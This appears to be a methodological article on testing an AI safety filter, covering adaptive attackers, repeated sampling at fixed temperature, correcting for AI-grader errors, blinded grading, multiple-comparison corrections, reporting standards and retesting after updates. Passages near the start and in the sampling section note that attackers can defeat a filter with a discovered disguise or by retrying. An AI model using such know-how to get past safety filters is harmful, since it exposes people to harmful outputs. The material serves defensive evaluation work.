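The rule of three assumes that future requests will resemble the test requests and won't depend on earlier answers. Suppose a filter fails on one request in 1,000, always because of the same unusual disguise. A test with 300 random requests will probably miss it. An attacker who discovers the disguise can use it every time and will nearly always succeed, even though the filter's failure rate on the test distribution is still one in 1,000.

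Attackers can keep trying even if they learn nothing from earlier attempts. If the filter fails on 1% of attempts, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

Published results can also be hard to convert into a bound because developers count different things. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined developers' reports of zero or near-zero failures. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic counted tasks with 30 attempts at each, so neither number can simply replace n in the formula. A report of "0%" without the number of trials doesn't even establish that there were no failures, because the figure may be rounded.

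The team therefore tests adaptive attackers separately, randomly assigning them to the guarded or unguarded system for a fixed number of hours. It reports how long they took to succeed and doesn't combine this result with the failure rate on fixed requests.

### Running a system that gives different answers

The team tests at the temperature setting that customers get. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers, but setting it to zero doesn't make a hosted model fully predictable, partly because the provider processes requests in batches. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that occasional safety failures persisted at temperature zero. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, since this can change the model's behaviour and increase the variation between questions.

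Each harmful request goes through each arm three times. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run of one small model matched the majority verdict of 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts, and three runs matched it for 95%. However, a majority verdict is a poor measure for a filter test, because a system that gives a harmful answer in 8 of 20 runs would count as safe even though an attacker would need only a few tries to get one.

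The team instead reports the average harm rate and the share of requests that get at least one harmful answer in three tries. If a request has a 20% chance of a harmful answer on each try, the chance of at least one in three tries is 49%. With more runs, the team could better estimate how often persistent users would get a harmful answer, but more runs can't replace more scenarios because they don't broaden the set of questions.

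Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends reporting how much each task's results vary between runs. Two systems with the same average can differ in how consistently they fail. If a system always fails on the same requests, its developer can look for the cause, but unpredictable failures are harder to fix and let users get past the system by asking again.

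### Grading the answers

Software counts the refusals and blocks, and a panel of AI models from several developers grades the remaining answers without knowing the arm. Even unbiased graders can distort the result. Suppose that the panel catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of all other responses:

| | True harm rate | Rate flagged by panel |
|---|---|---|
| Filter off | 5.0% | 5.45% |
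| Filter on | 2.0% | 2.78% |

The filter's relative effect appears to be 49% instead of 60%. Harmless responses are so common that the 1% error produces more than a third of the flags in the guarded arm.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for such errors when an evaluator wants to certify that a failure rate is below a limit. Humans label a small sample, which gives estimates of the share of harmful answers that the AI grader catches (TPR) and the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags (FPR). The limit α then becomes:

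- α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

With the panel's error rates, a 3% limit on the true harm rate becomes a 3.67% limit on the rate the panel measures. The method then lowers the pass mark to allow for chance and for uncertainty about the panel's error rates. If the panel grades 2,400 independent answers and humans have labelled 100 harmful and 900 harmless ones, the pass mark is about 2.8%. A system with a true harm rate of 2% would pass a little more than half the time, compared with over 90% if the grader were perfect.

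The fictional team can avoid much of this loss because its AI panel flags only about 780 answers across all arms and runs. Two blinded experts regrade all of them, which removes most of the false flags. The experts also grade a random sample of unflagged answers from each arm to estimate how many harmful ones the panel missed.

The experts' agreement also needs careful reporting. Suppose each expert marks 30 of 1,000 answers as harmful, and they agree on 20 of these. They agree on 98% of all answers, but on only half of the 40 that at least one of them marked as harmful. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A third expert settles the disagreements, still without knowing which arm each answer came from.

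### Unmasking the labels

Once the grades are final, someone outside the analysis team reveals which arms were A, B and C. The analysts then run the registered code and fill in the table, which gives 95% confidence intervals in percentage points.

| | Filter off | Filter on | Change due to filter | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, all types | 5.0% | 2.0% | −3.0 (−4.4 to −1.6) | 1.8% |
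| Cyberattacks | 7.0% | 2.0% | −5.0 (−8.3 to −1.7) | 1.9% |
| Fraud | 8.0% | 3.0% | −5.0 (−8.7 to −1.3) | 2.6% |
| Explosives | 3.0% | 1.5% | −1.5 (−3.5 to +0.5) | 1.5% |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 2.0% | 1.5% | −0.5 (−1.9 to +0.9) | 1.2% |
| At least one harmful answer in three tries | 8.1% | 3.9% | −4.2 (−6.2 to −2.2) | 3.6% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 2.0% | 3.2% | +1.2 (+0.7 to +1.7) | 3.1% |

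The filter clearly reduces harmful answers overall. It blocked 25% of the harmful requests, and a sham filter with the same block rate would have lowered the rate of harmful answers by only about 1.3 percentage points.

The results by type of harm need a correction, because four independent tests at the 5% level have up to a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the filter had no effect. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest has to be below 5% / 4, the next below 5% / 3, and so on, and the procedure stops at the first failure. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies this method to every comparison, not just the ones a user wants to report.

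Here the p-values are 0.3% for cyberattacks, 0.9% for fraud, 13% for explosives and 48% for the chemical and biological category. Only the first two pass. The filter may still help with explosives, but the test was too small to show this.

With the buyer's values for π and λ, the net benefit is 3.0 − 0.99 × 1.2, or about 1.8 per 100 requests, measured in needless refusals. Its confidence interval is about 0.3 to 3.3, so the filter passes the first part of the decision rule. It fails the second part because the upper limit for the harm rate on chemical and biological weapons is roughly 4%.

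The results support this conclusion: "At the tested settings, the filter reduced harmful answers to our fixed requests from about 5% to 2% and refused about 12 more of every 1,000 harmless requests. We found a reduction in harmful answers about cyberattacks and fraud. The filter did not meet the buyer's limit for chemical and biological weapons, and we did not find it better than a prompted general model."

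The buyer shouldn't install the filter based on this test, because the buyer's rule required both parts to pass. The buyer could test the prompted model against the same limit, or ask for a stricter threshold for weapons and repeat the test with new requests. Changing the 2% limit after seeing the result would defeat the purpose of registering it.

Another buyer could reach a different decision from the same figures. If just 100 in a million requests were harmful, the filter would be worth having only if one harmful answer were about 4,000 times as bad as one refusal.

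### What the report must disclose

Three recent documents offer guidance on reporting, although none is mainly about filters. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces the draft AI 800-2, which the agency opened for comment in January 2026. The International Network's document supplements this draft but doesn't cover safeguard testing, refusal testing or the interpretation of results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists 28 criteria for reporting tests of what models can do in chemistry and biology, and warns that meeting them isn't enough for attack exercises.

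Most of their advice still applies. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) reports that the NIST draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims that go beyond what a test measured. According to Princeton's comment, the draft also suggests publishing results for individual items as well as totals. Most of the following list comes from the draft, the network's guidance and STREAM. The last three entries are additions for filter tests.

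- the claim, and which results would have counted for or against it
- the registered plan and every departure from it
- the exact versions and settings of the model and the filter, and which other safeguards were active
- the numbers of requests, scenarios and runs, with an example request and answer
- the results and their uncertainty, for each arm and each type of harm
- how the graders worked, how often they agreed, and how the AI graders compared with humans
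- any disagreement about what the results mean
- the filter's block rate, and the harm rate and harmless refusals in the baseline run
- who was blind, and to what
- who chose and paid the evaluator, and who could delay or edit the report

The team should also keep complete logs, including the AI graders' output. Princeton's comment favours releasing transcripts, but unfiltered answers about weapons are too dangerous to publish. Under STREAM, the team can give sensitive details to an independent party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in the report.

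STREAM awards each criterion one point, half a point or none. A high score means readers have the information they need to judge the test, and even a badly designed test can score high if its report is complete.

### When an update calls for a new test

The result applies to the frozen versions, so whether an update calls for a new test depends on what changed:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
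| Filter's weights, threshold or written policy | Old and new filter on the same new requests |
| Underlying model or its hidden instructions | Every arm, including the baseline run |
| Wording of the refusal message only | The sample items from the settings sheet |
| New attack technique becomes public | The attack exercise, even if the system hasn't changed |
| Different users or uses | Harmless requests and the decision rule |

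After an update, the developer usually wants to show that the filter hasn't got worse. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a very small test would nearly always find none. The team has to set a margin in advance, perhaps an increase of 1 percentage point in the harm rate, and show that the confidence interval for the change excludes any larger increase.

This can take more requests than the original test. Suppose the old and new versions are equally good, with 1% of requests getting a harmful answer only from the old version and another 1% only from the new one. The team would need about 1,240 unrelated requests to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 1-percentage-point increase in the rate of harmful answers with 95% confidence, compared with about 435 to detect the filter's original effect.

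*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes two checks that would also suit a retest. A null test compares two runs of the same version, which shows how much results vary when nothing has changed. A positive control introduces a known change, such as a deliberately loosened threshold. If the test can't detect that change, then finding no difference between the old and new filters is little evidence that they behave the same.

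The buyer can rerun the 50 sample items every week to catch unannounced changes. This may miss small changes, so the report should also give the result an expiry date, perhaps six months after the test.
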